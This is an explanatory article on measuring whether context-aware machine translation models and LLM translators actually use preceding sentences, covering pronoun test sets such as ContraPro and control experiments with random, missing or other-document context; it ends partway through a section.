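# Measuring how much context-aware translation models use their context

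## What context-aware translation is, and what "using context" can mean

For most of its history, machine translation has worked one sentence at a time. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to convenience, because translation software processes text line by line and short inputs require less computation. A context-aware translation model also receives neighbouring sentences, usually the few before the one it is translating. It may need them because the right translation of some words depends on what came earlier.

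Pronouns are the standard case. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, illustrate it with two lines of subtitles. The first is "One of the Chinese worked in an amusement park." The second, which the model has to translate into German, is "It was closed for the season." German has three words for *it* (*er*, *sie* and *es*), and the choice depends on the grammatical gender of the pronoun's antecedent, the noun it stands for. Here the gender is clear only from the first sentence: *it* is the amusement park, and the German word for that, *Vergnügungspark*, is masculine, so the translation needs *er*. If the man had worked in a factory (*die Fabrik*), it would need *sie*, and if he had worked in a museum (*das Museum*), *es*. Supporting context means the context words that a reader needs to resolve an ambiguous word, which in this example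 are just the antecedent.

A model that sees only the second sentence has to guess the pronoun, and its training data favor *es*. In the data that Müller and colleagues used, English *it* was aligned with *es* about 33% of the time, with *sie* 8% and with *er* 6%; the rest of the time it was aligned with other words. A model that correctly writes *es* may therefore have chosen the most frequent pronoun without using the context.

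Because the gender belongs to the German noun, it matters whether the context is in the source or the target language. Source context is the preceding sentences in the original language, and target context is their translations. Sometimes only the target context determines which pronoun is correct. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) reproduces a French example in which the English noun "implications" can be translated equally well as *implications*, which is feminine, or *effets*, which is masculine. "They" in the next sentence must be *elles* after *implications* and *ils* after *effets*.

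### Three ways of supplying context

A standard neural translation model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors. The decoder generates the translation token by token and uses those vectors through attention, which takes a weighted average of them.

The concatenation model changes only the input text and leaves this machinery as it is. Tiedemann and Scherrer (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation with Extended Context*, joined each sentence to its predecessor, with a special token marking the boundary, and trained an ordinary model on the longer input. In the 2-to-1 form, only the source side is longer, and the model translates just the current sentence. In the 2-to-2 form, the model translates both sentences, and the software discards everything before the boundary token. *Focused Concatenation for Context-Aware Neural Machine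 Translation* (2022) describes the general procedure as a sliding window: the model translates *K* consecutive sentences, the software keeps the last, and the window moves forward by one. The decoder in such a model has just written its own translation of the context, so the target context available to it includes any mistakes it made there.

A multi-encoder model gives the context an encoder of its own and merges the results later. Designs differ in where the merging happens. In one that Lopes, Farajian and colleagues (2020), in *Document-level Neural MT*, describe, the extra encoder reads the two previous source sentences and passes its output to both the main encoder and the decoder through added attention layers. Mohammed and Niculae build a plainer one, with one extra encoder for source context and another for target context, and join the three outputs end to end before the decoder sees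 them. (Joining vectors after separate encoding is a different thing from joining sentences beforehand, though both go by the name of concatenation.)

The third way is to put the context in a prompt to a large language model. Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2025) survey the variants in *Beyond the Sentence*. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the text to translate. A few-shot prompt first gives some source sentences with their translations, which may be the preceding sentences of the same document. The user can request a translation of the whole document at once or go sentence by sentence in one conversation, where the earlier turns provide both source and target context. Most of these models have no separate encoder and process everything as one sequence, so they are similar to the concatenation model. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis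 via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* that research has moved towards large language models.

### The probability of a translation

All three designs assign probabilities to translations, and most tests of context use start from those. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th source sentence of a document and $y_i$ its translation, $T_i$ tokens long. Write $y_{i,t}$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{i,<t}$ for the tokens before it. Without context, the probability of the translation is

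$$P(y_i \mid x_i) = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} P(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t}, x_i),$$

and with context $C_i$, which may contain source context, target context or both, it is

$$P(y_i \mid x_i, C_i) = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} P(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t}, x_i, C_i).$$

*Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) treats the first formula as the second with an empty context, so a single model trained to translate both with and without context can compute both numbers.

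Suppose a model assigns *er* a probability of 0.1 when it is given only the sentence about closing for the season, and 0.6 when it is also given the sentence about the park. If the probabilities of the later words stay the same, the probability of the whole translation rises sixfold, and its natural logarithm rises by about 1.8. To measure these probabilities for a translation the model didn't write, the experimenter force-decodes it, which means feeding the model the translation word by word and recording the probability it assigns to each next word.

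Under the second formula, a model can still learn to give the same probabilities whatever $C_i$ contains. Fernandes and colleagues stress that an architecture that allows the use of context does not ensure it. The term $y_{i,<t}$ is a further complication. Once the decoder has written *er*, it can infer the gender of a second pronoun for the park later in the sentence from the first, without using the previous sentence.

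### Why BLEU and COMET barely notice a wrong pronoun

BLEU compares a system's output with a human reference translation. It calculates the share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is too short. Müller and colleagues give an example that shows how little a wrong pronoun can affect the score. The English sentence is "It could get tangled in your hair", where *it* refers to a bat. The German word for bat, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the reference is *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen*. A translation that differs only in starting with *Er* has one wrong token out of eight, counting the full stop. Because the mistake is at the beginning, it affects only one pair, one triple and one run of four, and the sentence scores 84 out of 100. A translation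 that gets the pronoun right but ends with *verheddern*, a good synonym for *verfangen*, scores lower, at 71.

BLEU also pools its counts over the whole test set. If 1,000 sentences of this length match their references except for 20 wrong pronouns, each at the start of its sentence, BLEU falls from 100 to 99.7.

COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a neural metric trained to predict human ratings of translations. A pretrained multilingual model turns the source sentence, the system's output and the reference into vectors, one per token, and COMET averages these into one vector per sentence. A second network compares the sentence vectors and predicts the rating. COMET handles synonyms far better than BLEU does, but a wrong pronoun is only one of many tokens in the average. The original COMET also scores each segment without the surrounding document, so its input doesn't include the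 earlier mention of the bat. The only evidence it has that *er* is wrong is that the reference happens to contain *sie*.

The difficulty goes beyond pronouns. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation project for 1,600 languages, compares automatic scores with human ones by hand and reports sentences in which only the key word is wrong. The meaning is lost, but the metrics still score these sentences well because nearly everything else is right.

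The effect is diluted further because few sentences in ordinary test sets need context, a scarcity that Wicks and Post (2023) point out in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*. Such sentences are still rare in recent benchmarks. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *Discourse Dependency*, measured how far back a reader must look to identify the names and pronouns in each segment of WMT24++ and WMT25. The distance is long for literary texts but not for most segments.

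### Contrastive and generative accuracy

One remedy is to score only the pronouns, by matching each one in the output with its counterpart in the reference. Müller and colleagues report that existing metrics of this kind often disagree with human judges, because a valid translation can use a different pronoun from the reference. Their test set, ContraPro, avoids this problem by testing the model on finished translations. The model computes the probability of three German sentences that differ only in the pronoun, which is right in one and wrong in the other two. Its contrastive accuracy is the percentage of cases in which it gives the right version a higher probability than both wrong ones.

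The sentences come from OpenSubtitles, a large collection of subtitles in many languages. Müller and colleagues used software to align the English words with the German ones, parse both sides, and link pronouns to their antecedents. They kept a sentence pair only if *it* was aligned with *er*, *sie* or *es*, both pronouns could be traced back to a noun, and those two nouns were also aligned. From these pairs they drew 4,000 examples for each German pronoun, 12,000 in all, so a model that always chooses *es* gets a third of them right. They then made two wrong versions of each German translation by swapping in the other two pronouns. They also changed any possessive that agreed with the pronoun, such as *seine*, because an ungrammatical version would be easy to reject without any context.

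The links to antecedents are the work of software, and they contain errors. In some items the recorded antecedent is merely another *it*, which matters for any test that later asks whether a model relied on the recorded word. Distance matters as well:

| Where the antecedent is | Items in German ContraPro |
|---|---|
| Same sentence | 2,400 |
| One sentence back | 7,075 |
| Two sentences back | 1,510 |
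| Three or more back | 1,015 |

The first row needs no context. A score over all 12,000 items therefore mixes two abilities, and some experimenters leave those 2,400 out.

Lopes and colleagues built the French counterpart, with 3,500 examples each for *il*, *elle*, *ils* and *elles*. French has two genders, so each item has only one wrong version, and guessing is right 50% of the time. The wrong version flips the pronoun's gender, keeps its number, and changes the adjectives and participles that agree with the pronoun. Lopes and colleagues dropped items whose antecedent was more than five sentences back. In 5,986 of the 14,000 items, the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun.

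Contrastive accuracy shows only that the model assigned the reference a higher probability than its altered copies, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. The model might never have produced any of these sentences on its own, and the translation it preferred could have contained the wrong pronoun. The model also receives the human translation of the earlier sentences as target context, whereas in real use it would have its own. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) warns that forced choices can make a model look better than its free output is, especially when people wrote the sentences it chooses between.

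Generative accuracy tests the model's free output. In Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's procedure, the model translates the passage, and a script checks that the translation contains the right word and none of the wrong ones. For test items that depend on an earlier choice in the target language, such as *implications* against *effets*, the model first force-decodes the given target context and then continues on its own. The check is crude because it penalises a good translation that avoids the pronoun, for instance by repeating the noun, and rewards one that contains *er* for some other reason. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt accept this and advise against reading much into small differences. Wicks and Post extend these tests with CTXPRO, a tool that uses hand-written linguistic rules to find sentences where other choices depend on context, such as how formal a pronoun should be or which verb to supply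 where English leaves it out.

### Four meanings of "using context"

Fernandes and colleagues say that "context usage" has no clear definition. People use the phrase for at least four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest sense of "using context" is sensitivity, which means that changing the context changes the model's output or the probabilities behind it. The change may be for the worse. For example, a model is sensitive to context if it refers to a park with the correct German pronoun *er* when it sees one sentence, but with the incorrect *sie* when it sees two.

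A model benefits from context if the context improves its translation by some measure, such as COMET, contrastive accuracy or the probability of the reference. A model that changes *es* to *er* once it sees the first sentence has benefited.

Correct reliance also requires that the improvement came from the right words, the supporting context. Accuracy cannot establish this, which is Mohammed and Niculae's main complaint. In their example, the German version of the first sentence begins *Ein Chinese*, which is masculine, like the noun that *it* actually refers to. A model that took *it* to mean the man would therefore still write *er* and be scored as correct. Lopes and colleagues illustrate the French set with a line about pies made from apples. The pronoun refers to the pies, *tartes*, but the apples, *pommes*, are also feminine plural, so either noun leads to *elles*.

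An explanation of a model's behaviour is plausible if people would have given the same one. The explanation is typically a list of the words that depended on context, or of the context words that mattered. Plausibility is separate from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model computed. For example, a method that always highlighted the nearest noun would often look sensible but reveal nothing about the model. A mismatch with human labels also doesn't prove that the model went wrong. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) gives cases where a French pronoun took its level of formality from earlier sentences. The detection method correctly flagged the pronoun, but this lowered its score because the annotators had labelled only gender.

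Different tests address different claims. Replacing or removing the context tests sensitivity, and also tests benefit if the experimenter scores the translations. CXMI measures benefit only as the average gain in the reference's log-probability when the model receives context. Editing the antecedent, attribution, and interventions on attention heads bear on correct reliance. Attribution divides the credit for a prediction among the input words, and attention heads are the units that carry out attention. Comparison with human annotations tests plausibility.

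## Models trained with the wrong context sentences

The usual evidence for early multi-encoder models was that they scored higher on BLEU than a sentence-level model trained on the same data. But besides receiving more information, the context-aware model has an extra encoder with its own parameters, and often an extra round of training. To isolate the effect of the content, an experimenter can keep the extra encoder and training and change only the sentences that go into the context encoder. One copy of the model trains with the true previous sentence, another with random words, and a third with one fixed sentence throughout. If the gain comes from content, only the copy trained with the true sentence should beat the sentence-level model.

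### Random words and a fixed sentence

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, ran this comparison on four language pairs. Three of the training sets were small: 209,000 sentences of Chinese-English TED talks, 220,000 of French-English talks and 329,000 of English-German news commentary. The English-Russian set had 2 million sentence pairs from subtitles. Each model received the same kind of context at test time as in training.

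Li and colleagues merged the context in two ways. With "outside" integration, the vectors of the current sentence attend to those of the context, and the model blends in the result before the decoder runs. With "inside" integration, the decoder attends to the two encoders separately and then blends the results. In both designs a gate, a set of learned weights between 0 and 1, controls the blend. The team first trained a sentence-level model, then added a one-layer context encoder and trained further. An outside model for English-German trained without this first step, and without sharing layers between the encoders instead, scored 28.5, below the sentence-level model's 28.9.

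They also varied dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step. Each cell below gives the BLEU score with a share of 0.1 and then 0.3.

| Model and context | Chinese-English | English-German | French-English | English-Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 18.0 / 19.7 | 28.9 / 30.2 | 36.5 / 36.9 | 30.3 / 31.1 |
| Concatenation, true | 18.1 / 19.1 | 28.5 / 30.2 | 36.2 / 37.3 | 30.4 / 31.2 |
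| Inside, true | 19.4 / 20.0 | 29.7 / 31.0 | 36.8 / 37.5 | 30.8 / 31.3 |
| Inside, random words | 19.5 / 20.3 | 29.9 / 30.7 | 37.0 / 37.4 | 30.8 / 31.4 |
| Inside, fixed sentence | 19.5 / 20.3 | 29.3 / 30.8 | 37.0 / 37.2 | 30.8 / 31.4 |
| Outside, true | 19.4 / 19.8 | 29.4 / 30.7 | 36.8 / 37.4 | 30.9 / 31.1 |
| Outside, random words | 19.4 / 20.1 | 29.6 / 31.1 | 36.8 / 37.3 | 30.7 / 31.1 |
| Outside, fixed sentence | 19.4 / 20.0 | 29.5 / 31.1 | 36.7 / 37.2 | 30.8 / 31.1 |

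In Chinese-English at the lower dropout setting, the true previous sentence raised the score from 18.0 to 19.4, and random words raised it to 19.5. Across all sixteen combinations of two designs, four language pairs and two dropout settings, true context beat both substitutes in four, by at most 0.2 points.

Dropout alone raised the Chinese-English sentence-level model from 18.0 to 19.7, a larger gain than the context encoder had given. The inside model's advantage over it with true context then fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. Li and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks once the sentence-level model is well tuned, but their figures support this only for Chinese-English and English-Russian. In English-German this advantage is the same at both settings, and in French-English it grows slightly.

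Two follow-ups tested what the context encoder was contributing. In one, Li and colleagues switched it off at test time, so that the network translated from the current sentence alone. A model that relied on the context should have got worse. In English-German at the higher dropout, the inside model trained with true context stayed at 31.0, and the outside model rose from 30.7 to 31.1. Both scores were above the ordinary sentence-level model's 30.2, so training with a context encoder had improved the rest of the network.

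In the other follow-up, Li and colleagues used no context encoder and instead added random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, to the ordinary encoder's output vectors. At the higher dropout, this model scored 19.9 in Chinese-English, 30.9 in English-German, 37.4 in French-English and 31.3 in English-Russian, which matches or slightly beats the outside model with true context. Combining the two gave no further improvement. They concluded that the context encoder acts mainly as a noise generator.

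### Why noise can raise BLEU

A translation network with tens of millions of parameters is trained on the same 200,000 sentences many times. It can lower its training error by memorising details of those sentences that don't carry over to new ones. This is called overfitting, and regularisation is any change to training that discourages it.

Noise works as regularisation because the same sentence gives the decoder slightly different vectors each time, so the decoder can't depend on their exact values. Let $h$ be the encoder's output for a training example, $L(h)$ the training loss, and $\varepsilon$ noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each component, independent across components. For small noise, a second-order expansion gives

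$$\mathbb{E}[L(h+\varepsilon)] \approx L(h) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_j^2}.$$

The first-order term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. The remaining term penalizes solutions where the loss curves up steeply around $h$, so that a small change in the vectors would spoil the translation. This penalty helps less with more training data because there is less overfitting to prevent. When Li and colleagues enlarged a Chinese-English training set from 500,000 to 5 million sentence pairs, the advantage of both random context and Gaussian noise gradually shrank.

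Research on translation with images reached a similar explanation. In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) gave a translation model a picture of the scene with each sentence, and a gate that controlled how much of the picture the model used. On one English-German test set, BLEU rose from 41.0 to 42.0. By the end of training, however, the average gate value on that set was about $10^{-21}$, so the finished model was not using the picture. The researchers attribute the gain to regularisation during training. *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (2023) uses the training control itself, on translation from deliberately corrupted English into three Indian languages. Its models averaged 43.1 BLEU on the main test set when trained and run with the right images, and 43.2 with random ones.

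Noise is a less obvious explanation for the fixed sentence because that sentence is the same at every step. Dropout inside the context encoder still adds some randomness, but the extra parameters may also help by themselves. Rikters and Nakazawa (2021), in *Revisiting Context Choices for Context-aware Machine Translation*, favour the explanation based on extra parameters. They trained multi-encoder models on about 220,000 sentence pairs of Japanese-English conversation and gave some of the models empty lines as context. From Japanese into English, the ordinary model scored 12.4 BLEU, compared with 15.3 with empty lines.

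Their other conditions suggest that the content of the context may also matter. Models trained with random sentences from an unrelated corpus scored 16.6, those with random sentences from the same corpus 17.7, and those with the true three preceding sentences 18.0. The last difference is well within the margin of error of about one point. Five human evaluators per translation direction, who could see the context, also compared models with true context and models with empty lines. For Japanese into English, they preferred true context in 131 of 400 sentences and empty lines in 48. But they didn't compare true context with random sentences from the same corpus, so their preference doesn't show that the context sentences had to be the right ones.

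### Tracing the improvements one by one

In *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?*, published a year before Li and colleagues' paper, Kim, Tran and Ney (2019) took the sentences that a context-aware model translated better than a sentence-level one and looked for a reason in the context. They counted a translation as better if it had a lower translation edit rate, which is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, relative to the reference's length. A native-level speaker of the target language then examined each case, along with the model's attention to the context and its gate values.

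| Apparent cause of the improvement | English-Italian | English-German |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun or other reference to something in the context | 21 | 2 |
| Word choice that fits the topic | 66 | 33 |
| No explanation in the context | 292 | 1,211 |
| All improved sentences | 379 | 1,246 |

Only 7.5% of the improvements overall had an explanation in the context, with 23% for Italian and 3% for German. In a typical unexplained case, the word order and vocabulary were better, but nothing in the previous sentence suggested either change. Some of these improvements are probably due to chance, since any two models will each do better on some sentences. The method also misses cases where the model used the context but the edit rate didn't fall, for example because it chose a valid word that wasn't in the reference.

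Their other results suggest that the models needed little information from the context. A context encoder that looked up a vector for each word and ignored word order did about as well as a full six-layer one. Keeping only the named entities, which made up 13% of the context's words in the German task, lowered BLEU by at most 0.2 points.

Kim, Tran and Ney conjecture that the main cause of the improvement was regularisation, because using some of the network's capacity for the context input leaves less for memorising the training data. With a dropout of 0.1, the context-aware model scored higher than the sentence-level model by 1.1 BLEU in Italian and 1.4 in German. With a dropout of 0.3, it scored lower by 0.2 in Italian and 0.3 in German. It also scored lower, 39.9 to 40.2, when they built the German sentence-level model from all the data of a large translation competition and then continued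 training with documents.

Li and colleagues used the same German training corpus, and their sentence-level model also scored 28.9 at the lower dropout. Raising dropout increased its score to only 30.2, while Kim, Tran and Ney's model reached 32.3. The English-German gain that remained in Li and colleagues' table might therefore have disappeared against a stronger sentence-level model.

### Pronouns after training with random context

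BLEU is a poor measure of pronoun translation, so the control also needs to be run on ContraPro, the German pronoun test. *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2023) did this with outside-integration models trained on 2.2 million English-German sentence pairs. One model trained with the true previous two sentences, one with two random sentences from the training set, and two with a half-and-half mixture. All four received the true previous sentences in the pronoun test. Contrastive accuracy was 46% after training with either true or random context, and 47% with either mixture.

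Appicharla and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to use information from outside the sentence even when it trains with random context. Their breakdown by distance suggests a less favourable reading:

| Where the antecedent is | Trained with true context | Trained with random context |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 71% | 70% |
| One sentence back | 36% | 36% |
| Two sentences back | 45% | 46% |
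| Three sentences back | 48% | 49% |
| More than three back | 62% | 68% |

Most items have their antecedent one sentence back, and on these both models score barely above the 33% expected from guessing. They chose correctly in over 80% of the items that needed *es*, the most common pronoun, but in only about 20% of those that needed *er*. Neither model seems to have learned much about pronouns from the context, though this is hard to tell without a sentence-level model for comparison. The models received only two sentences of context, so antecedents more than three sentences back weren't in their input. Something else must therefore explain the 68% in the last row, which Appicharla and colleagues take as a sign that random context helps with distant antecedents.

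They also tested the models with the current sentence as its own context. BLEU on news fell from 22.9 to 16.9 for the model trained with true context and from 22.7 to 14.1 for the one trained with random context, while one of the mixture models stayed at 23.0. They argue that if the context encoder only produced noise, all the models should have coped equally well. The drops show that the encoder's output can affect the translation (sensitivity), but not that context improves it (benefit), because a strange context can disrupt a model that gains nothing from a normal one.

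### What an average can hide

Li and colleagues' results show that a multi-encoder model can gain BLEU on a small training set without any information from the context. A model trained with true context may still use it where it matters, because two models can have the same BLEU while one translates many more pronouns correctly.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *You Are What You Train* when they trained English-German concatenation models on data with varying shares of examples that need context, such as pronouns with an antecedent in an earlier sentence. As the share rose, accuracy on test items of the same kind increased by up to 30%, while BLEU on an ordinary test set never fell more than 2% below the baseline. Training on examples of one kind, such as gender, barely improved accuracy on others, such as formality. The results also suggest that ordinary training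 data may contain too few examples that need context for models to learn to use it, which would be another reason why true context did so little in the earlier experiments.

The result also depends on the model's architecture. Li and colleagues trained their concatenation model only with true context, and it gained at most 0.4 BLEU over the sentence-level model and sometimes lost, so their control provides little evidence about concatenation models. Even among models with separate context encoders, the result depends on how the context encoder connects to the decoder. Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2024), in *A Case Study on Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation with Multi-Task Learning*, trained a German-English model to reconstruct the current sentence from its context as well as translate it. In a preliminary version, training with random context gave 20.9 BLEU, as good as training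 with true context. They then removed the layer that carried the context encoder's output directly to the final decoder, and the new model could hardly translate when given random context at test time.

For large language models, the closest counterpart uses prompts instead of training. Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, gave BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, one example translation before each line of an English-French dialogue. The example was either a random line or the previous one. For translation into French, using the previous line instead of a random one raised BLEU from 37.6 to 38.5 but lowered COMET from 0.634 to 0.614, after they cut surplus text from the output. They call the comparison inconclusive, but individual translations clearly changed with the context. In one, BLOOM correctly translated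 "they" as the feminine *elles* because the previous line mentioned girls (*filles*). In another, the previous line led it to choose the wrong sense of *glace*, which can mean ice cream or mirror.

The training experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and most used small data sets and outdated networks. Work from 2025 and 2026 appears to cite this control more often than repeat it. *Speech Translation Refinement using Large Language Models* (2025) gives sentences from other documents to a fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, but only at test time. Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Need Context?*, include a random-sentence condition but apply it to word alignments in human translations and train no translation model.

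## Trained models given missing, swapped or meaningless context

Another test uses less compute because it needs no retraining. The experimenter takes one trained context-aware model and changes only the context it receives while translating. The model's weights stay the same, so differences between its scores can't come from regularisation during training or from extra parameters.

Published tests use up to four conditions. With no context, the model receives just the current sentence. Correct context is the true preceding sentences. Other-document context is real sentences from a different document, and random-token context is meaningless tokens drawn from the model's vocabulary. The experimenter keeps both substitutes about as long as the correct context. Comparing the conditions two at a time isolates different effects:

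| Comparison | What a gap reflects |
|---|---|
| Correct minus none | The benefit of having the true context |
| None minus random-token | The damage from meaningless input |
| Other-document minus none | The effect of extra text that is fluent but irrelevant |
| Correct minus other-document | The value of this document's content |
| Other-document minus random-token | The extra harm from text that isn't language |

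A common summary is the score with correct context minus the score with random tokens. If $S$ stands for a score, the no-context score splits this gap in two:

$$S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{random}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{none}})}_{\text{benefit}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{none}} - S_{\text{random}})}_{\text{damage}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 30 with correct context and 27 with random tokens. If it also scores 27 with no context, the correct context raised its score by three points. If it scores 30 with no context, the correct context made no difference to the score, and the random tokens lowered it by three points.

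The split is fair only if the model can handle an empty context. If a model always had context in training, a missing context is unusual input, which lowers the no-context score and exaggerates the benefit of context. Varying the amount of context during training, so that some examples have none, avoids this.

### Random tokens in two small models

Mohammed and Niculae, whose study contains the amusement-park example, trained their models this way, with zero to five previous sentences. They compared a concatenation model and a multi-encoder model with a sentence-level model. All were small networks trained on TED talks. The correct context was the five previous source sentences and the model's own translations of them. For the random context, they replaced both the source sentences and the translations with random tokens from the vocabulary.

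They looked for good scores with correct context, and also for a difference between those scores and the scores with random context. They took this difference as a sign that the model was using the correct context. The last two columns below divide the difference into two parts.

| Target language and model | None | Correct | Random | Benefit | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, concatenation | 23.4 | 23.3 | 20.2 | −0.1 | 3.2 |
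| German, multi-encoder | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| German, sentence-level | 23.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −19.7 | 20.7 |
| French, concatenation | 35.8 | 35.6 | 27.9 | −0.2 | 7.9 |
| French, multi-encoder | 36.6 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| French, sentence-level | 36.2 | 9.4 | 5.6 | −26.8 | 30.6 |

The concatenation model's BLEU is higher with correct context than with random tokens, by 3.1 points in German and 7.7 in French. Mohammed and Niculae conclude from this that the model makes use of the correct context. But it does at least as well with no context, so both gaps arise entirely because random tokens lower the score. The German COMET scores show the same pattern, at 75.4 both with correct context and with none, and 68.2 with random tokens.

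The sentence-level rows show that the gap can be misleading on its own. This model was trained only on single sentences, and its translations became nearly gibberish when the correct context was joined to its input. It still scored higher with correct context than with random tokens, and its gap of 3.8 BLEU in French is larger than the concatenation model's gap in German. It is ruled out only because a model must also score well with correct context.

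One likely reason nonsense context does so much damage to the concatenation model is that its decoder writes the current translation as a continuation of the previous translations. When those are random tokens, the decoder has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data.

The multi-encoder model was almost unaffected. Its French score rose by 0.3 BLEU with either correct context or random tokens, so the content of the context sentences can't explain the gain. Mohammed and Niculae conclude that this model isn't using the correct context. They add that they tested only one simple multi-encoder design and that others may behave differently.

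Context helped the concatenation model with pronouns, even though it brought no gain in BLEU. With five sentences of context, the model's contrastive accuracy on pronouns rose from 45% to 58% in German and from 76% to 85% in French. The multi-encoder model stayed at 43% in German and fell from 76% to 75% in French. Better pronoun translation can have little effect on BLEU on the TED test set, because few of the words are context-dependent pronouns. Mohammed and Niculae used software that tags context-dependent words, and it tagged only 180 pronouns among about 41,000 tokens in the German set.

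### Real sentences from another document

Random tokens are both irrelevant and unlike language, so the 2024 study can't separate the effects of the two. Mohammed and Niculae (2025), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, added the other-document condition and tested nine language models on TED talks. Eight are Llama-2 and three models built on it by further training for translation (TowerBase, TowerInstruct and ALMA), each in two sizes. The ninth is EuroLLM-9B, which was multilingual from the start. They also ran two encoder-decoder baselines, a small concatenation model trained with the same recipe as before and NLLB, which they scored only without context because it translates single sentences.

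The context consisted of the five previous sentences with their human translations. In the other-document condition, the five pairs came from a different talk, but each was still a correct example of English-to-German translation. In the random-token condition, both halves of every pair were nonsense. One example includes the string "bore Engel delegate We WCF broad quattro bird".

They used two prompt formats. The generic prompt lists the pairs, labels each line with its language, and ends with the current sentence and an empty line for the translation. The explicit prompt adds an instruction to translate the sentence given the pairs above it. These are BLEU scores for German with the generic prompt (the baseline receives the same context without a prompt):

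| Model | None | Random | Other-document | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation baseline | 23.4 | 20.2 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 28.6 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 28.4 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20.8 | 1.5 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 2.1 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 25.5 |

The concatenation baseline loses 3.2 points with random tokens and nothing with sentences from another talk. Its sensitivity in the earlier study was therefore mostly a reaction to strange input. If it had relied heavily on the true sentences, irrelevant ones should have lowered its score too. The French scores follow almost the same pattern, with 35.8 for no context, 28.9 for random tokens, 35.4 for sentences from another document and 36.0 for the correct ones.

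EuroLLM-9B loses only 0.7 points with random tokens, and it scores about the same with sentences from another talk as with no context. The correct sentences add 2.2 points. Since the other-document prompt has the same form, length and kind of translation examples, 2.0 of those points must come from something specific to the talk. The French results support this: with the explicit prompt, EuroLLM scored 40.8 with no context, 41.4 with other-document sentences and 42.8 with correct ones.

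The scores don't show what the model took from the talk, which could have been the antecedents of pronouns, but also its subject or terminology. The human translations in the prompt may also have mattered, because they come from the same published translation as the reference. A model that picks up that translator's habits will match the reference more often without necessarily translating better. COMET, which depends less on exact wording, had a smaller gain of 0.6, from 85.7 with sentences from other documents to 86.3 with the true context. If the talks were in EuroLLM's training data, the true context might also have helped it reproduce a translation it had already seen.

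For Llama-2 13B, the other-document condition is needed to interpret the benefit of context as well as the damage. Correct context raised the model's score from 2.1 to 25.5, but sentences from a different talk raised it to 23.2, so all but 2.3 points of the gain came from having example translations to imitate. With a prompted language model, the difference between the scores with correct context and with no context therefore combines the value of the document with the value of seeing example translations.

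However, sentences from other documents aren't a perfectly empty control. Appicharla and colleagues used alignment software to link the words of human translations to the source sentence and its context. In German-English, adding the true previous sentence reduced the average number of English words linked to each source pronoun by 13.4%, because some links moved to the context. Adding a random sentence reduced it by 8.5%. The software was finding similar words in unrelated text, and a translation model may do the same. An unrelated sentence can also contain a noun of the right gender by chance.

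### Does resistance to nonsense mean that a model ignores its context?

EuroLLM and the Tower models did only slightly worse on TED talks when their context was random tokens. Mohammed and Niculae link this robustness to a lack of proper context use. A model that ignores its context can't be harmed by it, but a model could also be robust because it has learned to ignore only unhelpful text.

If robustness indicated poor use of context, the models with little damage should also have little benefit. The table lists eight of the language models in order of damage, again in BLEU for German with the generic prompt. It leaves out Llama-2 13B, whose no-context translations were too broken to serve as a baseline.

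| Model | Damage | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| TowerBase 13B | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| TowerBase 7B | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| ALMA 13B | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| ALMA 7B | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 19.3 | 1.2 |

TowerBase 7B and TowerInstruct 7B fit Mohammed and Niculae's interpretation, because random tokens do them almost no harm and correct context gives them no clear benefit. TowerBase 13B and EuroLLM-9B contradict it. Random tokens do them little harm too, but they gain the most from correct context, more than the three models that random tokens harm more. At least on this test, a model's reaction to random tokens does little to predict how much it gains from correct context.

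Their argument is better supported by pronouns. They also measured generative accuracy on ContraPro items whose antecedent was one to five sentences back:

| Target language and model | None | Random | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, concatenation baseline | 41.7% | 32.6% | 56.2% |
| German, EuroLLM-9B | 29.7% | 24.5% | 29.6% |
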